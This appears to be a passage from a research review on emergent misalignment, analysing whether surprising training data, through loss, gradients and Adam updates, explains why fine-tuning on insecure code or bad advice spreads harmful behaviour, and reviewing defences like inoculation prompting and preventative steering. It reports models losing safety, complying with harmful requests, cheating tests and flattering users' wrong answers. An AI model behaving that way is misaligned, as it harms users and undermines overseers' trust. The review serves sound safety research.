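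Training on the original answers made the models fulfill many more of the unsafe requests. With self-generated answers, the rise was far smaller on both collections. On Dolly, the model became slightly safer after one pass through its own answers, but after five passes it was a little less safe than at the start. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the models become less safe because the content is new, not because of the mechanics of fine-tuning. The five seeds were necessary because, after four passes through the original Dolly answers, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed alone.

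The result fits the argument from surprise well, but both kinds of answers were harmless. It therefore shows that less surprising data does less damage, not that surprise explains a difference between good and bad data. In addition, the study measured compliance with unsafe requests rather than emergent misalignment. It is also unclear how much safety training the model had, because Fraser and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained version.

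A model's own answers differ from answers written by others in content, length and quality as well as in how much they surprise the model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the same answers and making their openings easier to predict. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, and added the first six tokens of each answer to the prompt, after the words "The answer begins with:". The model could then copy the opening, so its loss on those tokens was low. The test prompts were the ordinary ones, without these additions.

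| Training method (summarizing conversations) | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreak attempts | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 99.4% | 90.3% | 25.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.1% | 30.6% | 52.7 |
| Answers rewritten by the model itself | 92.7% | 52.7% | 30.9 |
| First six tokens given in the prompt | 94.8% | 49.4% | 51.1 |
| Stock opening added to prompt and answer | 96.7% | 56.7% | 51.7 |

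When the model was given the openings, it stayed almost as safe as before and still learned the task. Rewriting the answers in the model's own words also protected its safety, but it learned much less about summarizing. This matters for all experiments with on-policy data, because if a model stays safe because it has learned almost nothing, the result provides little evidence about spread.

In the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues put a stock phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", in the prompt and at the start of every answer, followed by the real answer. The real answer was presumably about as surprising as before, but it no longer came first. This worked slightly better than revealing the real opening, and even a meaningless string of letters worked fairly well. So for this kind of safety loss, the position of the surprise seems to matter more than the total. However, none of the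 methods preserved resistance to jailbreaks nearly as well, so protecting the opening only partly solves the problem.

The Harvard experimenters who trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on bioethics also ran a test with on-policy data, and its result is harder to reconcile with the argument. They took 6,000 everyday prompts from a public training set. They trained one copy of the model on the original answers, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another on answers the model had generated itself. Both copies then answered the standard emergent misalignment questions.

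| Model | Alignment (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| Trained on its own answers | 87.9 | 92.3 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own answers raised its alignment score by 11 points, while the more surprising answers raised it by 3, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On a simple reading of the argument, the model's own answers should have changed it least. When the experimenters mixed the two kinds of answers, alignment rose roughly in line with the share that came from the model.

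Two things soften the conflict. First, the excess loss is zero only before the first update, and the model went through the same 6,000 answers eight times. By the second pass it was learning particular samples, which would have made its output less random, and a very small model makes fewer mistakes that way. The experimenters thought the gains came mainly from closer attention to the prompt. Second, the alignment score does not measure how much a model has changed overall. Training on other models' answers clearly did change this model, which lost 11 points of coherence and sometimes started an answer over halfway through, but the alignment score barely reflected this. Because a low-surprise dataset can move a score more than a high-surprise one, researchers cannot infer surprise from the size of a behavioral effect.

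### Does surprise predict spread?

None of this directly shows that more surprising data spreads further. The best evidence that it does comes from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of how single facts leak into unrelated answers. The researchers used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts ranged from plain facts to falsehoods and scrambled words. One, about hurricanes, ends by associating joy with the color vermilion.

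The researchers inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, usually for 20 to 40 consecutive updates, then tested the model on other sentences with the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A model that had learned the hurricane text answered that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. To measure how much the keyword leaked into the test sentences, they divided its probability after training by its probability before training and averaged this ratio over the sentences.

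They then tried to predict the leak from eight properties of each text before training, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The most reliable predictor was the keyword's probability in its context. The keyword leaked into other sentences when this probability was below about 0.001 (a loss above 6.9 nats), and hardly leaked when it was higher. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text.

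Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so the researchers could compare texts that taught the same word in more and less surprising ways. They also generated longer versions of the 48 texts that leaked most, adding intermediate ideas that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. This reduced the leak by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. The longer versions also gave more context, so surprise was not the only thing that changed, but two other ways of expanding the texts reduced the leak less.

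That strongly supports a link between surprise and spread, with no moral content involved, but it does not explain the link. Sun and colleagues considered the obvious explanation, that a model must raise an improbable word's probability more to learn it, and that this larger change spills over. The leak grew in step with learning in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. When the researchers discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes in PaLM 2, the leak fell by a median of 96% while the model largely kept what it had learned, so a model can evidently learn a surprising fact without spreading it much.

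The study also has limits as evidence about emergent misalignment. It tracked the spread of a word, which stayed mostly within its own theme. A text about vermilion affected sentences about colors far more than sentences about countries or jobs, whereas emergent misalignment spreads between unrelated topics, such as from car repair to bank robbery. The overall loss on the text, which is what the argument from surprise usually refers to, was also a less reliable predictor than the probability of the one word that mattered. If the same is true of bad advice, two datasets could have equal average losses and still differ greatly in how surprising their crucial words are.

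Surprise does not always predict how far a change in behavior will spread. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless datasets with nearly equal initial surprise, on a rough measure, differed more than tenfold in how far their effects spread to harmful requests. These results come from single training runs.

#### Two arbitrary rules

In natural language, badness and surprise are hard to separate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial language in which nothing is good or bad. Each prompt begins with a label for the task, followed by a sequence of "steps", written as short strings of tokens. Each task has two possible rules for which steps belong in the answer. For example, the answer might be the last step under one rule and the first step under the other. The researchers arbitrarily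 called one rule in each pair "aligned" and the other "misaligned".

They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on examples of both rules, then fine-tuned it to follow the aligned rule everywhere, as a stand-in for safety training. Next, they gave it about ten updates on the misaligned rule, for one task in one domain (a set of steps and the usual order in which they occur), and checked how often it followed the misaligned rule elsewhere.

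The misaligned rule spread even though no evil character or moral concept could have caused this. It spread further across domains for tasks the model had learned well, as measured by its accuracy on the aligned rule before the last stage. The argument from surprise predicts this, because the more reliably a model follows the aligned rule, the less probability it gives to the misaligned one, and the more surprising the new answers are. Part of the pattern arose because the model also switched to the misaligned rule more easily in the training domain on well-learned tasks, but a weaker version remained after the researchers allowed for that.

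Askin and colleagues offer a different explanation. If a model has learned a task well, it may use the same internal computation in every domain, so a change in one domain affects all of them. If it has learned the task poorly, it may use a different one in each domain. Both explanations predict the same correlation, which is based on only six tasks. The researchers did not report the pre-update loss on the misaligned answers, which might have helped distinguish them.

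Another of their experiments fits poorly with the argument from surprise. They varied the share of misaligned-rule examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. More exposure should have made the misaligned rule more familiar, so later training on it should have been less surprising and spread less. On the easiest task, exposure made little difference, and between 15% and 18% of answers elsewhere followed the misaligned rule. On the hardest task, the figure rose from about 7% to about 15%. As a share of the rate on the cell used for training (the combination of task and domain), it rose from about 20% to 37%. So familiarity seems to have helped the misaligned rule spread.

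This difficulty is real but not decisive. The models received 3,000 updates on the aligned rule between pretraining and the final stage, which may have made the misaligned answers about equally improbable in all of them, whatever they had encountered before. The figures are also rates measured after the final training, with no adjustment for the rates before it. A model that had encountered only the misaligned rule in pretraining may already have followed it more often on the hardest task. Still, a behavior can spread only if the model is able to produce it. An answer might be improbable because the model has suppressed a familiar behavior or because it has never learned the behavior, and these two kinds of surprise could have opposite effects on spread. The first case seems more relevant to large chat models, since their pretraining data contains plenty of bad advice and villainy.

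### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a rival predictor of spread that doesn't use surprise. They propose that misalignment appears on prompts that the model represents similarly to the training prompts. They measure this similarity using activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They ran the training prompts through the starting model, recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them. A new prompt's distance from the training prompts is one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that average.

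They tested the idea on 822 real user prompts, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. After fine-tuning several open models on insecure code or bad advice, they had a judge score how "evil" each answer was. They sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' average scores. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell with every step away from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

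That figure makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. Averaging over groups removes much of the noise from individual prompts, and the researchers report the layer that worked best, although many other layers worked too. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. A more serious problem is that in the three datasets of bad advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation, so open-endedness could account for part of the correlation. It does not seem to explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such pattern.

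Other work suggests the same. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterward. In their experiments with ordinary language, Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment generally spread most to prompts with the same task, even in a different domain. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring became worse at tutoring in general.

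The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, with the same advice inside a function, and turned insecure code into a conversation about code. Training on the code versions produced less misalignment than training on the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%. A chat model's loss is probably higher on a Python function that returns medical advice than on a normal reply. If so, misalignment spread less from the more surprising data here. But the researchers did not report the losses, so this is a guess.

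Distance and surprise could both matter, because they help explain different things. A dataset's pre-update loss is a single number, so it might help predict how strongly training will change the model overall, but it cannot show which prompts will bring out the change. Distance may explain where misalignment appears, but not how strong the overall change is. More importantly, Li and colleagues' main distance measure depends only on the prompts. In nearly all the EMERGE pairs, the good and bad datasets share their prompts, so every test question is equally far from both. This measure therefore cannot explain why the bad answers in those pairs had a much larger effect than the good ones.

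## From loss to gradient to weight update

If surprise makes bad answers change a model more than good ones, it must do so through the gradient, because the training algorithm computes weight updates from the gradient, not from the loss value. The link between loss and gradient is exact for a single token, but a training run averages the gradients of many tokens and usually rescales the result, and both operations weaken the link.

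### One token

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the score of token *k*, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the next token in the training answer is *y*. The loss on it is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

To find the gradient, differentiate this with respect to each score. The first part contributes −1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The second part contributes *p*ₖ. So

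$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gradient is the predicted distribution minus the correct answer, written as a list with a 1 for the right token and a 0 for all the others. An update moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the score of the right token and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

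The length of this gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) depends mainly on *p*, the probability of the right token. That token's entry is −(1 − *p*), and the other entries add up to 1 − *p*. If the model spreads the remaining probability thinly over thousands of tokens, the squares of their entries are negligible and the length is about 1 − *p*. If the model puts all the remaining probability on one other token, two entries have size 1 − *p* and the length is √2(1 − *p*), about 1.41 times as large.

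| Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) | Length of the gradient on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

When the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss grows about 44-fold and the gradient only about tenfold. A further fall to 0.0001 doubles the loss but lengthens the gradient by only about 1%. The gradient's length can never exceed 1.41, although the loss has no upper limit.

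Two answers with the same average loss can therefore produce gradients of very different sizes on the scores. The earlier ten-token answer with nine tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.01 has an average loss of 0.56 nats, as does the one with all ten tokens at 0.57. But the sum of 1 − *p* over the tokens is 1.9 for the first answer and 4.3 for the second. If bad advice is surprising in only a few words, its loss overstates its gradient on the scores, compared with a good answer in a mildly unfamiliar style.

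### From scores to weights

Training changes weights, not scores, so the derivation needs one more step. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each score changes as each weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient on the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p_y) = J^\top(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}_y),$$

where **p** is the predicted distribution and **e**_y is the list with a 1 for the right token. *J* can stretch or shrink the gradient on the scores, and it differs from one context to the next.

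*ProFit* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing tokens to train on, includes a theorem that the length of the weight gradient is at least γ(1 − *p*), where γ is a constant. The paper concludes that less probable tokens "inevitably induce larger parameter gradients", but a lower limit doesn't prove this. A token with a probability of 0.5 could have a longer weight gradient than one with a probability of 0.1 if the weights have more influence on the scores in the first token's context.

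The theorem also assumes that a small change in the weights can move the scores in any direction. This assumption fails in many of the experiments on emergent misalignment. LoRA usually leaves the output layer fixed, and in Qwen2.5-14B that layer computes more than 150,000 scores from 5,120 numbers. Training the earlier layers can then move the scores in at most 5,120 independent directions, so γ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

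The tendency still seems to hold in practice. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that in Mistral and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, gradients are smaller for tokens that the model is more confident about, and that most of the variation in gradient size comes from the token's probability rather than other features of its context. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning, improbable tokens are rare but contribute most of the total gradient. So premise 2 of the argument from surprise (that a lower loss gives a weaker gradient) is a good rule of thumb for individual tokens.

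### How training on one example affects another

The same algebra gives a formula for spread. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked how one update on a training example changes the model's predictions on a different example. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the full derivation for a simple classifier. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η times the gradient. To a first approximation, the change in any other prediction is that weight change multiplied by the prediction's own sensitivity to the weights. For a training example *u* and another example *o*, this comes to

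$$\Delta \log \mathbf{p}(o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u).$$

*G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's scores, **p** − **e**_y. *K* is the product of the two examples' *J* matrices, and it is large when the same weights affect both examples. *A* depends only on the other example and keeps that example's probabilities adding up to 1.

Ren illustrates the formula with a network that reads handwritten digits. After one update on a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but its prediction for a 0 barely changes. For language models, the formula adds up such effects over all the tokens of both answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some made-up answers after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Discern Truth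 from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, but only to the first token of each answer.

In this formula, surprise affects only *G*. How far a change spreads also depends on *K*, so the effects of training on two equally surprising datasets can spread very differently. *K* depends on the answers as well as the prompts, because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the part of the answer it has already seen. *K* can therefore differ between good and bad answers to the same prompts, whereas the distance measure of Li and colleagues is the same for both. A gap in spread could remain after matching the runs on surprise.

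The formula also gives changes in log-probability, which can be large without noticeably affecting what a model writes. A rise of 3 nats makes an answer about 20 times as probable. If that raises its chance from one in a million to one in 50,000, a researcher who samples a few hundred answers will almost certainly not see it.

All this is an approximation for small steps of plain gradient descent. Ren points out that it leaves out momentum, which common training algorithms use. It is probably most accurate when fine-tuning stays close to the starting weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a distance penalty keeps the model near its starting weights, fine-tuning behaves like learning governed by *K*. In Ren's digit experiment, *K* changed a good deal during training, but its ranking of which digits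 affect each other most stayed fairly stable.

### When gradients cancel

An update usually uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and this average can be small even when each gradient is large. In the fruit example, suppose the model gives "apple" and "pear" a probability of 0.5 each. An "apple" answer produces a gradient of −0.5 on the score for "apple" and +0.5 on the score for "pear". A "pear" answer produces the reverse. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each answer, the average gradient is zero. If the answer is always "pear", the raw loss is the same, but the gradients are identical and their average has a length of 0.71.

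The average gradient on the scores at a given point in the text is the model's probabilities minus the frequencies in the data. Its size is therefore tied to the excess loss (the part that training can remove) rather than the raw loss. By Pinsker's inequality, its length is at most the square root of twice the excess loss at that point. If the excess loss is close to zero, the average gradient on the scores must be too, so a version of premise 2 holds for averages.

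For on-policy data, the average gradient starts at zero only if we average over all the answers the model might give. A real dataset contains only a sample of those answers, often one per prompt, so some of the gradient remains as noise. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that tokens where the model is uncertain, and any continuation has a fairly low probability, tend to dominate supervised fine-tuning when there is little data. A large gradient may then reflect which continuation happened to be in the dataset more than any mistake by the model.

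Gradients from different kinds of tokens can also partly cancel each other. In a reinforcement learning experiment, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produce a gradient about four times as large as the gradient of all tokens together. The remaining tokens must cancel most of that gradient, unless the researchers averaged the two gradients over different numbers of tokens. Cancellation is probably stronger in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning makes some answers more probable and others less.

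Evans remarked that no example in the insecure-code dataset counteracts the wider change. In terms of gradients, this means that no example cancels the part the others share. Suppose 6,000 examples each have a gradient of length 1, and a tenth of that length lies in a direction they all share, such as "be more malicious", while the rest is specific to each example and points in unrelated directions. When the gradients are averaged, the shared part keeps its length of 0.1, but the rest shrinks to about 1/√6,000, or 0.013. The shared part is small in each example but dominates the average. If bad answers have more in common with each other than good answers do, they could therefore change a model more even if each one is no more surprising. This would be an alternative to the argument from surprise, though it involves the same gradients.

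### The effect of Adam

Most fine-tuning runs do not use plain gradient descent. They use Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. At each update it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where *m̂* is the average gradient, *v̂* is the average squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages include a correction for having started at zero.

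At the first update, each average contains a single gradient *g*, so *m̂* is *g*, the square root of *v̂* is the absolute value of *g*, and their ratio is either +1 or −1. Every weight whose gradient is much larger than ε moves by the same amount, η. The first step therefore moves the model the same distance whether the loss is 5 nats or 0.5. On-policy data also moves it that far, even though its gradient is only sampling noise.

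After that, the size of each step depends on how consistent the gradients are. If one weight's gradient is 0.001 at every update, the ratio stays at 1 and the weight moves by η each time. If another weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, then with Adam's usual settings the ratio soon settles at about 0.05, and each step reverses the previous one. The first weight moves much further, although its gradient is a thousand times smaller.

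Premise 3 states that a weaker gradient gives a smaller parameter change. Taken literally, this is false for Adam's first step, but surprise can still matter in two less direct ways. First, a dataset that the model already predicts well has an average gradient close to zero, so its gradients are mostly noise and its steps tend to cancel, while a dataset with a large excess loss keeps moving the weights in the same direction. Second, Adam scales its steps by a slow-moving average of past squared gradients, so if the gradients shrink as the model learns, the steps shrink too.

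The effect of surprise also depends on whether good and bad examples are in the same run. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not of each example, so the more surprising examples in a batch still have more influence on the direction of the step. When separate models are trained on good and bad data, as in the comparisons that show bad fine-tuning spreading further, Adam largely cancels the difference in overall gradient size.

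### Measured gradients of harmful and harmless data

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, measured these gradients directly on a mix of the two kinds of data. They wanted a defense for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, which may include harmful examples. In their main setup, they trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 800 grade-school math problems with solutions and 200 harmful requests with compliant answers.

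At the start of fine-tuning, after standard safety training, the harmful examples had larger gradients than the harmless ones, as the argument from surprise predicts. But Nguyen and colleagues plot the distributions without giving averages, so the size of the difference is unclear. The two groups also differ in subject and probably in length. And, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments, the harmful examples are requests the model would have refused.

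Nguyen and colleagues safety-trained their second model with an added penalty on how much a small change in the weights could reduce the loss on harmful answers. Afterward, the gradients of the harmful examples were smaller than in the first model, and smaller than those of the harmless examples. The model still learned to refuse, which they note keeps the loss on harmful answers high. Harmful answers therefore seem to have a high loss but a small gradient in this model. That is possible because of *J*. For an improbable token, the gradient with respect to the scores is near its maximum, so the weights must have had less influence on those scores, or the gradients of different tokens must have canceled.

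Both models were then fine-tuned in the same ordinary way on the mixed data. On 699 malicious prompts, the first gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time and the second 13.0%. The second also solved more math problems (16.0% against 10.9%), so it had not simply become harder to train. If harmful answers were about equally surprising to both models, this is good evidence that the harm comes from the gradient, which the loss only roughly indicates. The experiment used a variant of Adam, which largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size, but the harmful and harmless examples shared batches, so their relative gradients could still affect the outcome. The experiment doesn't show that smaller gradients would help as much in a run on bad data alone.

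### The direction of the first step

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf compared only the directions of gradients, not their sizes. The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 195 test items on subjects other than code, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length. The "margin" is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Its gradient points in the direction that would raise the margin fastest.

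For each dataset, Nadaf computed the loss gradient on 64 training examples and kept only the sign of each entry, which gives the direction of Adam's first step. Nadaf used signs because raw gradients vary with how surprising a dataset is and how long its answers are. The cosine between this step and the gradient of the margin measures how directly the step leads toward misalignment. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

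Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code framed as educational, where the user openly asks for it. The step from the insecure version pointed slightly more toward misalignment, with a difference in cosine of about 0.0014, or 7% of the level the two shared. The difference was positive in 69% of the 75 groups of related test items and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both steps have the same size, so the difference must come from their direction. A purely mechanical account, in which bad data differs only by producing larger updates, would not predict this.

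The direction of the first step does not explain why bad data is worse than good data either. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed toward misalignment slightly more than the first step on insecure code, with a cosine of 0.0233 against 0.0192. Insecure code with the answers assigned to the wrong prompts scored higher still, at 0.0316. A random direction scored 0.000003, so something about training on real text of any kind clearly raises this margin at first, though Nadaf did not find out what. A high cosine is therefore not a sign of bad data, and only the comparison between the two framings of the same code is evidence about intent.

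Using signs does not completely remove the effect of surprise. The direction can still depend on how the 64 examples are weighted within the batch, although Nadaf writes that it does not. If one example has a gradient of +3 on some weight and two others have −1 each, the total is positive, but halving the first example's gradient makes it negative. The most surprising tokens therefore still have the most influence on the signs. Reframing the same code as educational may change which tokens those are, so some of the difference in direction could come from surprise.

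Nadaf also trained models on both versions of the code, with three random seeds each, and measured the margin six times over 375 updates. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 20 updates. Insecure code had raised the margin by an average of 37.4 nats after 20 updates and 39.5 after 375, compared with 34.5 and 35.0 for educational code. The cosine-like measure from before training predicted fairly well which test items would move most (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80), but it did so for both datasets, so it mostly reflects how easily each item moves under any training.

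Misalignment rates in the models' actual answers overlapped between the two datasets. On the eight standard questions, the starting model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned, and after training on educational code, between 4.5% and 8.0% were, the reverse of the usual order. One likely reason for the overlap is that the model favored the aligned answers by an average of 79 nats before training, so a shift of 39 nats toward the misaligned answers still left the aligned ones far more probable in most cases.

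The first step is also a poor guide to where training ends up. Nadaf compared the same gradient with the total weight changes in three published models that had become misaligned after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The cosines were between 0.003 and 0.004, five to seven times lower than for the first step on insecure code. This comparison mixes different subjects, but it suggests that the weights of a misaligned model do not lie far along the direction that is steepest at the start of training.

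Nadaf also placed a framing before the insecure-code examples so that the bad behavior gave little new information about the speaker. The first training step then pointed less toward misalignment. A scrambled version of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The framing again changed the gradient's direction rather than weakening it. Nadaf did not train models with the framing to see whether they would behave better.

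## Making the same bad answers less surprising

Good and bad answers differ in many ways besides how surprising they are. Several experiments avoid this problem by keeping the bad answers fixed and changing only the prompt or the model's internal state, so that the answers become easier or harder to predict. If surprise drives emergent misalignment, making the same bad answers more predictable should reduce it.

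### Insecure code for a security class

The original insecure-code study included a control of this kind. Betley and colleagues trained models on conversations in which users openly asked for the insecure code, for example to teach a class, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the models had still learned the task, writing insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

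Betley and colleagues took this as a sign that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its answers. An assistant that hides a security hole in an unsuspecting user's program seems malicious, while one that provides an insecure example on request does not. But the request also makes the insecure code more probable, so we would expect the same result from the argument based on surprise.

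An invented example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of two characters, 99% decent and 1% malicious. For an ordinary request, the decent character has a 0.01% chance of writing a certain piece of insecure code, and the malicious one has a 5% chance. The loss on that code is 7.4 nats, and there is an 83% chance that the malicious character wrote it, so training on it favors that character. If a teacher asks for the code, each character might write it 5% of the time. The request then lowers both the loss, to 3.0 nats, and the chance that the malicious character wrote the code, to 1%.

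A different prompt could distinguish the two readings. If a hint about the code's layout made both characters ten times as likely to write the code, the loss would fall to 5.1 nats, but the chance that the author is malicious would stay at 83%. This hint should reduce emergent misalignment if the surprise reading is right, but not if the intent reading is.

The educational control cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can the slight difference in direction between the first gradient steps on the two datasets. There appears to be no published measurement of how much the request lowers the loss on the code.

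### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea more generally. Researchers train the model on prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then test it without that instruction. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. The method also worked in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

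This instruction states the bad intent outright, whereas the teacher's request removes it. The intent reading can still cover this instruction in a broader form, in which the weights don't have to account for malice that the prompt already explains. In the example above, a model that is already 99% malicious because of its prompt can become only slightly more so when it sees the code.

Tan and colleagues' own explanation is closer to the argument from surprise. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. Some of their best evidence comes from traits with no moral content, which show that inoculation does not require malice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model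 later answered in capitalized English 75% of the time under a neutral prompt. When they included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Without either instruction, it learned both traits.

In another experiment, the researchers changed which answers an instruction made likely. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When this second stage used a standard "helpful assistant" prompt, the model spoke German even when told "You are Bob". When it used "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish under the Bob prompt. Without the first stage, training with the Alice prompt did not prevent German from spreading to the Bob prompt.

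So the same words worked only after the model had learned to expect German from them. This is good evidence for the surprise explanation. However, the first stage also taught the model to switch languages according to the name in the prompt, which may have helped confine German to Alice. In a similar test, where Alice stood for capital letters, her name worked much less well than a direct instruction.

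#### Which instructions work

If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly should protect against it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behavior before training and how well it then worked as an inoculation.

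| Behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that only passes the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers in math | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurants higher if a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |

Instructions unrelated to the behavior, such as "Answer in English", worked much less well. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a placebo prompt about writing code did not prevent emergent misalignment. The placebo was worded much like an effective prompt but did not mention errors.

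These correlations are the closest published link between a trait's probability under the prompt and its later reduction, but they cover only behaviors that the training data demonstrated directly, not misalignment that spread from elsewhere. Wichers and colleagues also measured visible behavior rather than loss, and the two can differ. None of their instructions made the Qwen2-7B base model write code that cheated the tests, yet the same instructions reduced cheating after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that common inoculation prompts often failed to bring out either bad advice or broad misalignment before training, possibly because the model rejected them. In these cases, an instruction could still have made the bad answers much more likely without making them common enough to appear in a sample.

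Other results don't fit well with one reading or the other. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers in which the trained model named the owl as its favorite animal from about 10% to 25%. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented the rise, but telling it that it loved birds did not. An instruction to hate owls poorly explains a love of owls, so mentioning the word seems to have mattered more than the instruction's meaning.

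The dataset of unpopular tastes is evidence against surprise as the explanation. A malicious assistant has no obvious reason to enjoy out-of-tune recorder solos, so the "malicious, evil" instruction probably did little to make such answers predictable, yet it prevented the misalignment that training on them causes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice in these answers anyway, but it is hard to tell whether it does without the losses.

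### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced preventative steering, which changes the model's activations rather than its prompt. To find an "evil" vector, researchers average a model's activations over evil answers and over good ones, then subtract the second average from the first. They add a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the model can fit the data without learning the trait in its weights.

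*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with inoculation prompting in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after one training run on each dataset.

| Bad training data | Test questions | No defense | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | General | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
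| | Same domain | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Medical advice | General | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| | Same domain | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Legal advice | General | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 |
| | Same domain | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Security advice | General | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| | Same domain | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

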